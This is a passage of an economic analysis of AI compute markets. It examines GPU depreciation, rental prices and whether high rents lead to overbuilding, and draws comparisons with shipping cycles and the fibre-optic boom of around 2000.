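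Some GPU buyers also plan for short useful lives. ARPU reports that Scaleway assumes three years, and Amazon retired some servers and network equipment early at a cost of about $920 million. Cao and colleagues say that data centres typically keep a GPU for about three years, roughly the length of its warranty. The chip may no longer be useful by then, or its first owner may just have a better use for the space.

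#### The reply from old chips and their rents

Nvidia's Colette Kress answered that A100s shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization". Blockworks attributes this to a cascade in which chips first train new models, then run finished ones, and later do lighter work such as serving videos. But Burry's charge is about full cost. A busy A100 shows that someone will pay more than its electricity and upkeep, but not how much the chip earned in its fifth year or whether that was enough to justify its price.

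Resale prices are more helpful. Cao and colleagues fitted curves to eBay prices and found that a V100 kept about 37% of its launch price after four years and 18% after five. Six-year straight-line depreciation would leave a similar 33% and 17%. The A100, which cost $12,000 at launch in May 2020, still sold for $1,900 in March 2026, when a six-year schedule would have valued it at a few hundred dollars. The curves rest on few data points, with none from the first three years, and the latest prices come from a shortage. Even so, the resale prices are decent evidence that six years was a reasonable schedule for those two generations.

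The reply that looked strongest was based on rents. Economists measure depreciation by how fast the rent of an unchanged machine falls as it ages, and in 2026 the rents of several old chips rose. The venture capital firm a16z, using Ornn's data, put GPU rents between 9% and 143% above a six-year straight-line depreciation schedule. Both a16z and Ornn had an interest in the result. *Investing in Ornn* announces an investment by a16z's cryptocurrency arm and promotes Ornn's protection against falling GPU values as a replacement for "crude straight-line depreciation schedules".

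An H100 in its fourth year rents for about $3 an hour, many times what it costs to run, so the claim that a GPU is nearly worthless after two or three years is wrong.

They are less conclusive about six-year accounts, because a chip whose rent falls in a straight line loses value faster than straight-line accounts assume. Suppose a chip's rent starts at $6 an hour and falls steadily to zero over six years. By the end of the third year, the owner has collected three-quarters of all the rent the chip will ever earn, but the accounts still value it at half its price. Rents that stayed 9% above this line would still be too low to justify that value, while rents 143% above it would be more than enough if they lasted.

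The result also depends heavily on the test date. The H100 came out in September 2022, according to 정. A straight line falling to zero over six years from the $4.70 rent Cheah remembers reaches about $2.28 in October 2025, when SemiAnalysis's one-year contract rent was $1.70, a quarter below the line. By September 2026 the line was down to $1.57, and Ornn's H100 rent was $3.28, more than twice as high. The percentages are rough because these rents come from different indices and contract lengths, but the test would have supported Burry's charge when he made it in autumn 2025 and clearly contradicted it a year later.

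Neither result settles how long Blackwell chips will last. Most of the GPUs in the dispute are less than three years old, and Burry and the companies disagree about the fourth, fifth and sixth years. A B200 installed in 2025 reaches its fourth year in 2028, when Vera Rubin and probably its successor will be competing with it. Old chips earned so much in 2026 largely because customers couldn't get new ones, and a six-year depreciation schedule is justified only if they keep earning once new ones are available. Long contracts such as CoreWeave's A100 deal into 2029 are better evidence than spot rents, because a customer has promised to pay in those later years, though CoreWeave hasn't said how much.

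A GPU's useful life also depends on rents. SemiAnalysis points out that higher rents keep old GPUs worth running for longer, so their owners collect income for more years before buying replacements. A shortage therefore makes new projects look more profitable in two ways. If a company responds to a year of high rents by planning on six years of use instead of three, its expected income rises and its break-even rent for a B200 falls from $4.13 to $2.51, even though no B200 has yet been in use for four years.

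## Can a shortage itself lead to overbuilding?

A shortage can lead to overbuilding when many companies order chips because rents are high today, and the chips all arrive a year or two later. Economists have modeled this since the 1930s. Shipping and telecoms are common examples, but economists dispute the shipping evidence, and the telecoms boom had more to do with a bad forecast than with high prices.

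### The cobweb model

Mordecai Ezekiel, an American agricultural economist, set out the best-known version in 1938. Farmers decide how much to plant based on this year's price, but they sell the crop next year. After a high price they plant too much, and the glut pushes the price down. They then plant too little, and the price rises again. On a graph of supply and demand, the price's path looks like a cobweb. Ezekiel dated the idea to 1930, when economists in Italy, the Netherlands and the United States apparently worked it out independently, according to the history *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*.

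The same thing could happen with GPUs. Suppose that at a rent of $3 an hour, customers want 100,000 GPUs and owners just cover their full cost. Customers want 20,000 more GPUs for every $1 the rent falls. For every $1 that this year's rent is above $3, companies arrange to have 16,000 more GPUs next year, and they arrange to have 16,000 fewer for every $1 it is below.

In the first year, late deliveries leave only 80,000 GPUs, so the rent is $4. Companies respond by adding GPUs, and the next year there are 116,000. Customers take them all only when the rent falls to $2.20. The table also shows a stronger response, in which companies add 25,000 GPUs per dollar.

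| Year | Rent if companies add 16,000 GPUs per dollar | Rent if companies add 25,000 GPUs per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $2.20 | $1.75 |
| 3 | $3.64 | $4.56 |
| 4 | $2.49 | $1.05 |
| 5 | $3.41 | $5.44 |

The general rule is

next year's rent − $3 = −(supply response ÷ demand response) × (this year's rent − $3)

With a supply response of 16,000 and a demand response of 20,000, each swing is 80% as large as the one before, so the swings shrink toward zero. Raising the supply response to 25,000 makes each swing 25% larger than the last. If the two responses are equal, the rent keeps alternating between the same two values.

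Nobody knows these numbers for GPUs. Few customers would drop out over a modest increase in rent, so demand probably responds little to price, and the swings are probably large. But TSMC and the memory makers can produce only so much, so companies can't add as many GPUs as they would like when rents are high. The bottlenecks of 2026 may therefore have prevented some overbuilding.

The model suits crops better than chips, because a farmer decides how much to plant each year, while a company that bought too many GPUs still has them the next year. In the example, capacity falls from 116,000 to about 87,000 in a single year, which could hardly happen with chips that last five years. A real glut would probably last longer unless demand grew.

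It is also odd that the companies keep expecting this year's rent to continue when they are wrong every time. Later economists first assumed that producers adjust their forecasts gradually, and then that they make the best forecast they can from what they know. Suppose companies expected $3 before the shortage and now move their forecast only halfway towards the actual rent. Even with the stronger supply response, the rent goes from $4 to $2.38 and then to $3.08, and the swing is almost over. The risk of overbuilding therefore depends on how much a high rent today changes the rent companies expect several years from now.

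The fall in H100 rental prices from their 2023 peak to $1.70 in October 2025, followed by a new shortage, looks like one cycle of the cobweb model. One cycle is not enough to tell whether the swings are growing or shrinking, and demand for AI was changing at the same time.

### Do shipowners buy too many ships in good times?

Dry bulk ships carry raw materials such as coal, grain and iron ore. Their owners often charter them out, which means renting them for a fixed period. A new ship takes one to four years to build, so when the amount of cargo suddenly increases, charter rates can rise a long way before any new ships arrive. The industry also has decades of data on rates and second-hand prices.

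*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) studies how shipowners fared after good times. Using data from 1976 to 2010, it compares ship earnings, second-hand prices and investment in new ships with owners' later returns above those of a safe investment. The return includes the change in the ship's value as well as its income. For example, an owner who pays $30 million for a ship, earns $5 million in a year and sells it for $20 million has lost 17%, even though the charter income was excellent.

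High earnings, high ship prices and heavy investment all tended to come before low returns. Greenwood and Hanson explain this with a model in which shipowners expect strong demand to last longer than it does and take too little account of the ships their rivals are ordering. The same could happen with GPUs. If ten companies each think the market has room for 20,000 more GPUs, and each orders 5,000 to meet a quarter of that demand, together they order 50,000.

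*Sinking Ships* (Doshchyn, 2023) extended the data to 2020 and reached a different conclusion. It measured the link between prices and later returns for five-year-old, mid-sized ships, separating global recessions from other times. In recessions the link was strong. When prices were lower by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they typically vary), the extra return was 12 percentage points higher over the next year and 25 points higher over two years. Outside recessions, the estimated link was small and could easily have been due to chance.

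If that is right, good times in shipping don't predictably lead to bad ones. The pattern comes from slumps, when owners who can't pay their debts have to sell their ships and the obvious buyers, other shipowners, are also short of cash. Ships then sell for less than they are worth, and anyone who can still afford one does very well. Forced auctions of ships rise sharply in recessions, which supports this explanation.

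Doshchyn attributes the disagreement to the longer period, small differences in the data and a different statistical test. The dispute isn't settled, but the evidence that ships bought in a slump do well is now much stronger than the evidence that ships bought in a boom do badly. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a similar result for shares. Greenwood and others (2019) found that industries whose share prices had risen sharply were more likely to crash but didn't necessarily earn lower returns on average.

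For GPUs, Doshchyn's explanation makes debt more worrying than high rents alone. Neoclouds that borrow 70 to 80% of the cost of their chips might have to sell those chips if rents fell and lenders pulled back at the same time. Doshchyn expects the shipping results to apply to other industries that need a lot of capital, but doesn't test this for AI.

One reason for caution about the comparison with dry bulk shipping is that GPU ownership is more concentrated. The largest dry bulk owner has only about 3% of the fleet, so its orders hardly affect charter rates. A hyperscaler buys enough GPUs to lower the rents on the ones it already has, which should make it more careful about overbuilding. But large owners don't reliably prevent overbuilding, because container shipping has much larger companies than dry bulk and has also ended up with too many ships.

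### The fibre boom

American telecoms companies overbuilt on a huge scale in the late 1990s. Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) reported that they had laid nearly 40 million miles of optical fibre in the United States and spent about $90 billion in five years, running up enormous debts. Worldwide, companies laid 100 million miles in two years, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*, published in June 2001. Only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. (These distances almost certainly count every strand, so a mile of cable with 100 strands counts as 100 miles.)

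The annual price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell 89% in two years, from $1.8 million in 2000 to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*, a 2003 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Internet News' *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* reported that bandwidth prices between major American and European cities had fallen by about 70% a year for three years, which would leave less than 3% of the original price. Several network owners filed for bankruptcy, including Global Crossing and Williams Communications.

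All this building happened mainly because executives and investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every three months or so, not because prices were high. Traffic was really doubling about once a year. Odlyzko points out in *What caused the telecom crash* that another mistake was applying the internet's growth rate to the whole network, when the internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. The last column of the table shows what Odlyzko's growth rates would mean after four years.

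| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Demand should therefore have grown about fourfold, and Odlyzko estimates that it did. If internet traffic had doubled every three months, it would have grown about 65,000-fold, and the new networks would have been far too small.

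The length of fibre grew only fivefold over the same four years, not much more than demand. Most of the excess came from new equipment that sent many colours of light down a single fibre, raising the capacity of each one about 100-fold. Together the two increases multiplied potential capacity by about 500. Companies would have had to buy the equipment to use much of that capacity, but they could meet new demand cheaply without laying more cable.

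#### Where the comparison with AI works

Debt played a large part in both booms, and companies had to commit money long before they could know what demand would be. The economist Shane Greenstein told Gerena that telecoms companies had made "large, up-front capital investments in an uncoordinated way" while all expecting huge demand. AI companies also rely on many of the same signs of growth as one another, such as token counts and the revenue of a few labs.

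Those signs are easy to misuse. The number of tokens passing through OpenRouter doubled in about six weeks in early 2026. At that pace it would grow about 400-fold in a year, so the six-week rate is a poor basis for planning a data centre. Applying Anthropic's revenue growth to all demand for compute would repeat the mistake of applying the internet's growth rate to the whole telephone network.

Real growth in AI use doesn't rule out overbuilding either. Odlyzko notes that total telecoms service revenue was still rising during the crash. Equipment suppliers and the investors who had paid for too much equipment were still in serious trouble. Wang and Chen similarly argue that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much investment while companies are installing it.

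#### Where it fails

Most of the fibre lay unused, while customers in 2026 took almost every GPU they could find. GPU owners could collect rent as soon as their machines worked, and many had a customer before buying. This difference is important, but the 5% figure makes the telecoms companies look more foolish than they were. Once a company has dug a trench, adding spare strands costs little, so some unused fibre was sensible.

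An installed GPU also can't be made 100 times more powerful, as a fibre cable can, by changing the equipment at each end. Better software can get more tokens out of it, but most hardware improvements require buying new chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. An excess as large as the one in fibre is therefore very unlikely.

The last big difference is that fibre lasts for decades. Robert Atkinson of Columbia University told Gerena that companies could buy the assets of bankrupt carriers for "one cent on the dollar". Those buyers could wait years for traffic to grow, but anyone who buys a bankrupt neocloud's GPUs has to make money from them quickly.

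### Would growth soon absorb an excess?

The best reason to worry less about overbuilding is that demand for AI may grow fast enough to use up any spare capacity. Suppose there are 30% more GPUs than customers want at a rent that covers full cost. If demand doubles every year and nobody adds chips, the excess disappears in about four and a half months.

Companies won't stop adding chips, because many of their orders are already on the way. The time needed is then

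years = ln(1 + excess) ÷ [ln(1 + demand growth) − ln(1 + capacity growth)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If capacity grows by 60% a year while demand doubles, the same 30% excess lasts about 14 months. If demand also grows by 60%, the excess never goes away, even though 60% is very fast growth by the standards of most industries. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI capital spending will rise from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Demand would therefore have to absorb a lot of new chips as well as any that were already spare.

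Telecoms companies also said that their glut was temporary. Odlyzko expected it to last a long time even with traffic doubling every year, according to another set of his slides, *Internet growth myths*, and that forecast held up well. Wired (2004) reported that over the previous year prices had fallen another 49% between European cities and 55% between American ones, while internet traffic had more than doubled. Cheaper equipment probably caused some of the fall, but fast growth had clearly not restored prices three years after the crash.

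Demand growth is more likely to absorb an excess of AI compute than it was with fibre, because the excess would probably be much smaller. Potential fibre capacity had grown about 125 times as much as demand, so demand that doubled every year would take about seven years to catch up. At the same rate, demand would catch up with an AI excess of 30%, or even 100%, within a year.

The short life of GPUs should also help clear a surplus. Suppose there are 120 GPUs for every 100 that customers want, demand is flat and nobody buys more. If a fifth of the GPUs wear out or become obsolete each year, the excess is gone in ten months. Ships last about 25 years, so if 4% are retired each year, a surplus of the same proportion takes more than four years to clear.

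That calculation assumes an even mix of ages, but after a boom most chips are new. If capacity has been doubling every year and chips last five years, only about 3% are in their final year. Retirements would then remove GPUs more slowly than scrapping removes ships, at least at first. Owners might replace chips early if they needed the power or space, but they would have less reason to do so in a glut.

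An excess of GPUs could end within a year or two and still leave their buyers worse off than if they had kept their money in the bank. Suppose the excess costs an owner $1 an hour in the third year of a GPU's five-year life. To still earn a 10% return, the owner needs an extra 58 cents an hour in each of the last two years. The owner of a ship with 22 years left could make up the loss with an extra 11 cents a year for each dollar lost.

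### What a high rent says about capacity in two years

In October 2026 a B200 rented for $8.77 an hour on the spot market, about three times the $2.83 needed to recover its cost over five years. That price was good evidence that customers could have used more GPUs at that moment, but much weaker evidence for a company placing a new order.

Chips ordered that month would arrive around the end of 2027 and would have to earn an average of roughly $2.83 until at least late 2032. The order could still make sense even if the rent fell by two-thirds before delivery, so a high rent leaves some room for error.

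But the rent doesn't show how many GPUs other companies have ordered. In the cobweb example, the rent fell from $4 to $2.20 in one case and to $1.75 in the other, solely because companies had added different numbers of GPUs. Hoarding could make the fall larger, because hoarded GPUs may return to the market just as new ones arrive.

A better forecast would start with the number of GPUs due for delivery and how many of them customers have already agreed to pay for. An order backed by long contracts is much safer for a neocloud than one based on today's spot rent. The risk of overbuilding remains, though, because a lab that signs for five years is also guessing how much compute it will need, and it may be unable to pay if it overestimates by enough.

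## When would a fall in rents show overcapacity?

A fall in rents is strong evidence of overcapacity if rents on new chips no longer cover their full cost, long contracts get cheaper along with spot rentals, and rents stay low for several quarters. A fall that doesn't meet these conditions usually has a more ordinary explanation.

### The argument from falling rents

The case for treating a fall as a sign of a glut has four steps:

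1. Companies can't add or remove many GPUs within a few months, so capacity is nearly fixed in the short run.
2. An unused hour earns nothing, so owners cut rents until customers take every GPU.
3. If rents fall and stay down, capacity must have outgrown demand at the old rent.
4. If rents drop below full cost, the builders expected more demand than they got.

Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel, made this argument in October 2026. 龙's *Ken Griffin详解“AI大跌”* reports that he compared GPUs to airline seats. Filling an empty seat costs an airline almost nothing, so it gains by selling the seat for even $20, and fares collapse when airlines have too many planes. Griffin expects GPU rents to go into free fall if supply ever exceeds demand. Michael Burry endorsed the warning within days, though IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*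 (2026) noted that rents at the time showed no sign of oversupply.

Others had already treated falling rents as a warning in 2025. Peter Berezin, chief strategist at BCA Research, advised investors to watch AI adoption and GPU rents. Sharecafe's *BCA Research Warns of Emerging AI Bubble* reports that adoption then seemed to be peaking and rents were falling. Berezin estimated that five large technology companies would own about $2 trillion of AI assets by 2030. Depreciating those assets over five years would reduce the companies' combined profits by about $400 billion a year. The Financial Times pointed to the B200, whose rent had fallen from about $3.20 an hour in early 2025 to $2.80 later that year, according to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. Rents began rising within months of both warnings.

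The most detailed forecast, theCUBE Research's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (August 2026), argues that shortages of memory, chip packaging and power are delaying the point at which the industry learns how much compute customers will pay for. In analyst Dave Vellante's main scenario, these shortages keep the boom going through 2027 or longer. He thinks a break is most likely in 2028 or 2029, and leans towards 2029. For him, the clearest sign would be rents and utilisation falling together. Falling rents wouldn't worry him if the chips stayed busy.

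Vellante also thinks a break requires lenders and investors to stop covering the gap between spending and income. Later that month, SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia was planning financing platforms with BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and others to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, though the agreements were not yet final. That money could delay a break, but it would also pay for more chips, which might make any eventual surplus larger.

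Some people expect trouble for reasons other than rents. Alex Davis, whose investment firm Disruptive has backed AI companies aggressively, expects a "significant financing crisis" as early as 2027 or 2028, according to Fortune (2025). He is worried about developers building data centres before they have found a tenant. Bank of America is more optimistic and projects that demand will exceed supply through 2029, according to Tunguz. Vellante considers that year the most dangerous.

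### How well do the steps hold?

The number of GPUs on the rental market can change much faster than anyone can build a data centre. Tenants can sublet idle machines, and a company can start renting out GPUs it had kept for itself. In the earlier example of a million GPUs, customers were hoarding 45,000 chips while only 100,000 were open to new renters. If those customers released all their hoarded chips at once, the open market would grow by 45% and rents could plunge without anybody installing a new chip. The fall would still hurt a company that had mistaken hoarding for lasting demand and built more capacity to meet it.

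Owners also don't always cut rents to fill idle GPUs. On-demand providers often hold their posted prices for months, so a surplus may appear first as idle machines. Griffin's airline comparison has a similar weakness, because airlines sell most seats within months of the flight, while GPU owners collect much of their income from contracts that last several years. Spot rents could collapse without affecting most of that income until the contracts ended or tenants stopped paying.

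The link between a lasting fall and supply outgrowing demand is close to arithmetic, but it is easy to read too much into it. Suppose that when rents fall by 1%, customers use ε% more GPU-hours. Then

new rent = old rent × (demand growth factor ÷ capacity growth factor)^(1/ε)

If demand (the number of GPU-hours customers would take at the old rent) doubles while capacity grows to 2.1 times its old level, the rent falls by 22% if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is 0.2, but by only 5% if ε is 1. Nobody knows ε for GPUs, but if it is low, rents can fall sharply even when demand is booming and capacity grows only slightly faster. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of the surplus.

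Rents can fall below full cost even when builders judged demand correctly, if they overestimated how long their chips would last or underestimated how cheap new ones would become. Low rents may also be temporary, as the B200's were in early March 2026.

ARPU argued in July 2026 that no company would raise prices in a glut, just after Amazon raised them by 20% for customers who reserve its most powerful Nvidia machines. The increase is decent evidence about July, but weak evidence about 2028, when many of the chips ordered in July will be in use. Digital Citizen was more careful in August, when rents were rising for the A100, H100 and B200. It concluded that GPU capacity was still valuable, but that companies might be investing too much.

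### Other reasons for a fall

#### Newer chips

A new chip can lower the rent of an old one even when demand for computing is growing. Suppose a B200 does three times as much work as an H100 and rents for $6.30 an hour. Work that takes an H100 one hour then costs $2.10 on a B200. While B200s are hard to get, customers who can't wait pay $3 an hour for an H100. Once B200s are easy to get, nobody who can use one will pay more than $2.10 an hour for an H100.

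| | B200s scarce | B200s available |
|---|---|---|
| B200 rent per hour | $6.30 | $6.30 |
| Price of one H100-hour of work on a B200 | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| H100 rent per hour | $3.00 | $2.10 |

The H100's rent has fallen 30%, but the price of a fixed amount of computing on the newest chips hasn't changed. Customers who had been stuck with H100s are paying less and H100 owners are earning less, which can happen without a shortage of customers.

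In practice the technical gap can be much wider. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips in 2026 could produce 30 times as many tokens per second on the most advanced models as Hopper chips a year earlier. If that were the right comparison and B200s were freely available at $6 an hour, an H100 would be worth 20 cents an hour, which is probably less than it costs to run. But some of the gain came from a year of software improvements, some of which also help Hopper, and many jobs don't need the most advanced models. Even so, rents for older chips could fall a long way if Blackwell chips became plentiful.

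Griffin also doubts that chips five or six years old will keep earning high rents, and says investors are becoming less willing to count on income from a chip's seventh, eighth and ninth years. This worry is better read as one about obsolescence than overcapacity, because better chips could replace the old ones and end that income even if the industry had built exactly as many new chips as customers wanted.

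#### Cheaper hardware and the end of a scarcity premium

If the installed price of a B200 fell from $70,000 to $50,000, its full cost would fall from $2.83 to $2.13 an hour. Competition between new buyers could then push rents down by a quarter, and those buyers would still earn a normal return. At that rent, companies that had paid $70,000 would lose 70 cents on every rented hour. They would have paid too much for their chips, but customers might still want every GPU the new buyers installed.

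Rents can also fall a long way because a shortage ends. If supply rose to match demand, competition would eventually bring the B200's spot rent down 68%, from October's $8.77 to its full cost, without any surplus. The customers who had paid most for quick access would probably see the largest cuts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes SpaceX's November price cut as the end of a premium that small customers had been paying.

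#### Different sizes and terms

An average rent can fall because the mix of deals changes. If half the deals are for large linked clusters at $5 and half are for small ones at $3, the average is $4. If large clusters then make up only a fifth of the deals, the average drops to $3.40 even though both prices are unchanged.

In 2024, according to KrASIA, customers in China moved from yearly contracts for several servers to renting a few cards for a few hours. Small rentals usually cost more per hour, so this change alone would have tended to raise the average rent. But it probably lowered owners' income by leaving more hours unsold between customers.

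Contract length can also distort rents. For most of 2026, almost all new chips went into five-year contracts, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). That left so few chips for contracts under three years that a handful of deals set the short-term rent. When owners offer more GPUs on shorter terms, that rent can fall sharply even if the five-year rent hardly changes.

#### Better software

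If new software does the same work in 30% fewer GPU-hours, customers can give up 30% of their GPUs, and rents may fall. But each GPU-hour now does about 43% more work, so it is worth more to anyone with more work to do. If customers respond by increasing their workload by more than 43%, they will need more GPUs than before.

An article on the community site of CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, gives a similar example in which the price of tokens halves, use rises fivefold, and spending rises to 2.5 times its old level. The article's pessimistic case is therefore that AI gets cheaper but people don't use much more of it. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported in November that use had surged while spending growth had slowed sharply, so extra use doesn't always make up for lower prices.

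### A falling rent can still reward building

Whether rents cover full cost matters more than whether they are rising or falling. If the B200's rent fell 43%, from $8.77 to $5, a new B200 would still earn almost twice its full cost. If the rent rose 50%, from $1.50 to $2.25, a company that expected it to stay there would still be wrong to buy one, because the rent would not cover the full cost.

A sensible plan also allows for some decline in rents. KrASIA's industry veteran considered an 80% fall over five years natural, and a buyer can plan for that rate of roughly 28% a year. For example, the owner of a $70,000 B200 who collects $5 an hour for the first two years needs only about $1 an hour for the next three to earn a 10% return.

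Now suppose the rent is $2 in the third year. The early owner is doing very well, but a company that buys a B200 at the same price that year and earns $2 for the next five years will lose money. The best way to tell whether the industry is building too much is therefore to compare expected rents with the cost of the next chip.

A steady fall in rents could still ruin builders without a dramatic glut. Gradient Flow's *The Bear Case for AI Data Centers* describes GPU rental as a low-margin business in which better chips, more efficient models and new competitors push prices down. If rents kept falling faster than the cost of new chips, owners would earn too little over the chips' lives even with strong demand, which counts as overbuilding under the definition used here.

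### Telling a surplus from ordinary ageing

Wang and Chen argue that no single test can settle whether AI is in a bubble, because each one depends on doubtful assumptions. The same is true of tests for whether a fall in GPU rents shows overcapacity. The table lists seven such tests, with the result to expect from each if the industry had too many GPUs and the result to expect if a particular chip were just getting old.

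| Test | In a surplus | In ordinary ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Rent against full cost | New chips earn less than their full cost | Old chips earn less each year, but new ones cover their full cost |
| Breadth | Rents fall for old and new generations together | Rents fall mostly for older generations |
| Contract and spot | Spot rents fall, and long contracts for the newest chips follow | Long contracts get cheaper for old chips but not for the newest |
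| Utilisation | More GPUs sit idle even after rent cuts | Old chips stay busy at lower rents until owners replace them |
| Renewals | Tenants leave or sublet and rent nothing in their place | Tenants leave old chips for newer ones |
| Orders | Buyers cancel orders for the newest chips, and servers go unsold | Buyers stop ordering old chips and order new ones |
| Duration and speed | Rents fall much faster than usual and stay low for several quarters | Rents fall by roughly a quarter each year |

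The comparison of rents with full cost deserves the most weight because it is closest to the definition of overbuilding, but its result depends on how long the chip is assumed to last. The comparison should use the rents new customers pay on long contracts, because few owners earn the spot rent for five years.

Utilisation is a weaker sign of overcapacity than Vellante's forecast suggests. Owners keep their chips running at rents far below full cost, so anyone waiting for idle chips might miss most of the glut. Vellante partly avoids this problem by counting only "productive" utilisation, or work that earns enough to recover the investment. But that measure falls by definition whenever rents drop below full cost, so it is no longer a test separate from rents.

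Renewals and orders are easy to misread without knowing why a customer left. According to Parekh, Anthropic decided in November not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. That is a sign of surplus if Anthropic no longer needed the capacity, but only of the chips' age if it moved the work to newer ones. Unsold servers, such as those The Information reported that month, are more worrying, but a server can also go unsold because the buyer has no power for it or can't get a loan.

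Vellante suggests separating finished sites that are waiting for electricity, which have a construction problem, from sites that have power but few customers, which have a demand problem.

#### The fall of 2024 and 2025

The long fall in H100 rents looks like ordinary ageing combined with a real surplus, at least in China. At 28% a year, ageing alone would have cut rents by about 24% in ten months. KrASIA reported a fall of about 50% in China over ten months of 2024, so ageing explains roughly half of it. Rents for the RTX 4090, a gaming card that companies also use for AI, fell by about 40% to 45% over the same period. A source told KrASIA that an H100 data centre could take more than five years to recover its cost, which would be too slow for most investors.

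The evidence from H100 rents is more mixed. An H100 rented for about $2.85 an hour in early 2024 and $1.70 on a one-year contract in October 2025. That 40% fall in about 20 months is almost exactly what ordinary ageing would produce, though the close match is partly luck because the two prices are for different kinds of rental. The fall is much steeper when measured from the 2023 price of $4.70, but that price included a large scarcity premium.

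The other tests point more towards a surplus. Start-ups were reselling hours they no longer needed, and contract rents fell as well as short-term ones. The B200 was getting cheaper too, even though it was new. An H100 that cost $50,000 to install had to earn roughly $2.13 an hour over five years to break even, so at $1.70 a new buyer could expect to lose money unless rents recovered.

Rents recovered quickly. In October 2025, when SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 rent reached its low, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* cited an H100 rental price that had fallen 88% since January 2024. By March, SemiAnalysis's one-year rent was $2.35, above the $2.13 that a new buyer needed. Someone applying the tests in October would have correctly found that there were too many H100s at the time, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that companies should stop building.

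#### The fall of mid-2026

The fall in rents in May and June 2026 fails most of the tests for a surplus. The B200's spot rent fell 31% in about three weeks, far too fast for ageing to be the cause, but even its low of $4.22 was almost 50% above full cost. H100 rents fell only slightly, Baseten faced a steep price increase on its B200 leases, and large orders of new GPUs still took a year or more to arrive.

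The B200's rent was at a record high a month after its low. The fall was too short, and rents stayed too high, to indicate overcapacity. Utilisation figures might have shown whether some owners had idle machines in June, but they could hardly have changed that conclusion.

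## Did the price falls of November 2026 reveal a surplus?

The price falls of November 2026 were good evidence that the GPU shortage was easing, but they did not show that companies had already built too much. Rents for the newest chips fell from record highs and in early December were still about three times full cost. Cheaper long contracts and unsold servers were more worrying, but it is hard to tell how common either was.

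### What fell, and when

The B300's rent fell first. On Ornn's index of completed rentals, it peaked in mid-October and had fallen 24% by 24 November. Rents for the H200 and B200 peaked in early November and had fallen 16% and about 9%, respectively, by the same date.

That day SemiAnalysis told its clients that "we are starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown" (The Information, quoted by Parekh). Its first example was SpaceX. According to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), SpaceX had cut its asking price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12, close to what Anthropic and Google pay for far more GPUs.

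SemiAnalysis also told clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to other customers from early 2027 for about $5 an hour, 23% less than the $6.53 on Ornn's index. Neither company had confirmed any of this when 自由時報, a Taiwanese newspaper, published its article on 27 November, and Anthropic's reasons were unclear.

At the end of November, The Information reported unsold servers and "a sudden overhang of supply". Days later, it reported that start-ups were trying to rent out servers they didn't need. On 4 December, SemiAnalysis wrote in a public post that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in November, the first monthly fall for many contracts. The Chinese technology site IT之家 quotes the post in *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026).

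| What fell | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| B300 spot rent, Ornn | Mid-October to 24 November | −24% |
| H200 spot rent, Ornn | Early November to 24 November | −16% |
| B200 spot rent, Ornn | Early November to 24 November | −9% |
| SpaceX's asking rent for small Blackwell clusters | November | −20% to −35% |
| B300 and GB300 contract rents, SemiAnalysis | October to November | −10% |
| Some long leases, The Information via Faisal | A few weeks in autumn | −30% to −40% |

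Some of these falls are probably the same event measured twice. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 on 28 November, which means it was about $11.50 a week earlier. If those figures come from Ornn's index, the B300's October peak was between $14 and $15. In that case, SpaceX's old price was close to the peak market price, and SpaceX cut it after the market had fallen by about a quarter.

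The H200 offer is also less of a bargain than it looks. The $6.53 price was for an H200 available in November, while SpaceX had to find renters for 50,000 of them in early 2027. A provider renting out that many GPUs at once usually has to offer a discount. H200s also rented for $5 as recently as mid-August, before the price climbed to about $7.77 in November.

### The case for a surplus

The best argument for a surplus is that contract rents fell along with spot rents in November. In June, contract rents seem to have held up, so a few customers leaving the small spot market could reasonably explain the fall in spot rents. That explanation works less well for November, because customers who sign for a year or more consider future rents as well as today's.

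Faisal cites an earlier report by The Information that rents on some long leases had dropped 30 to 40% within a few weeks. A fall of that size from July's $4.00 an hour for a six-year GB300 contract would bring the rent down to between $2.40 and $2.80. A B200 needs $2.41 an hour to pay for itself over five years, even if it is rented out for every hour. The GB300 costs more than the B200, so some of these leases might not cover their full cost.

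But long rents had probably risen well above $4.00 by October, since almost every other rent had. A 35% fall from $6, for example, would leave $3.90. We would need the actual rents on the new leases to settle this, and those are private.

A fall of 30 to 40% on some leases could also be consistent with SemiAnalysis's 10%. If two contracts in every seven got 35% cheaper and the others didn't change, the average would fall by 10%. The large cuts may have come from a few owners who urgently needed customers.

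Server makers were also cutting prices and shortening delivery times to sell their stock, according to Faisal. Shorter waits are normal when a shortage ends, but the price cuts suggest that some sellers had more servers than they could sell.

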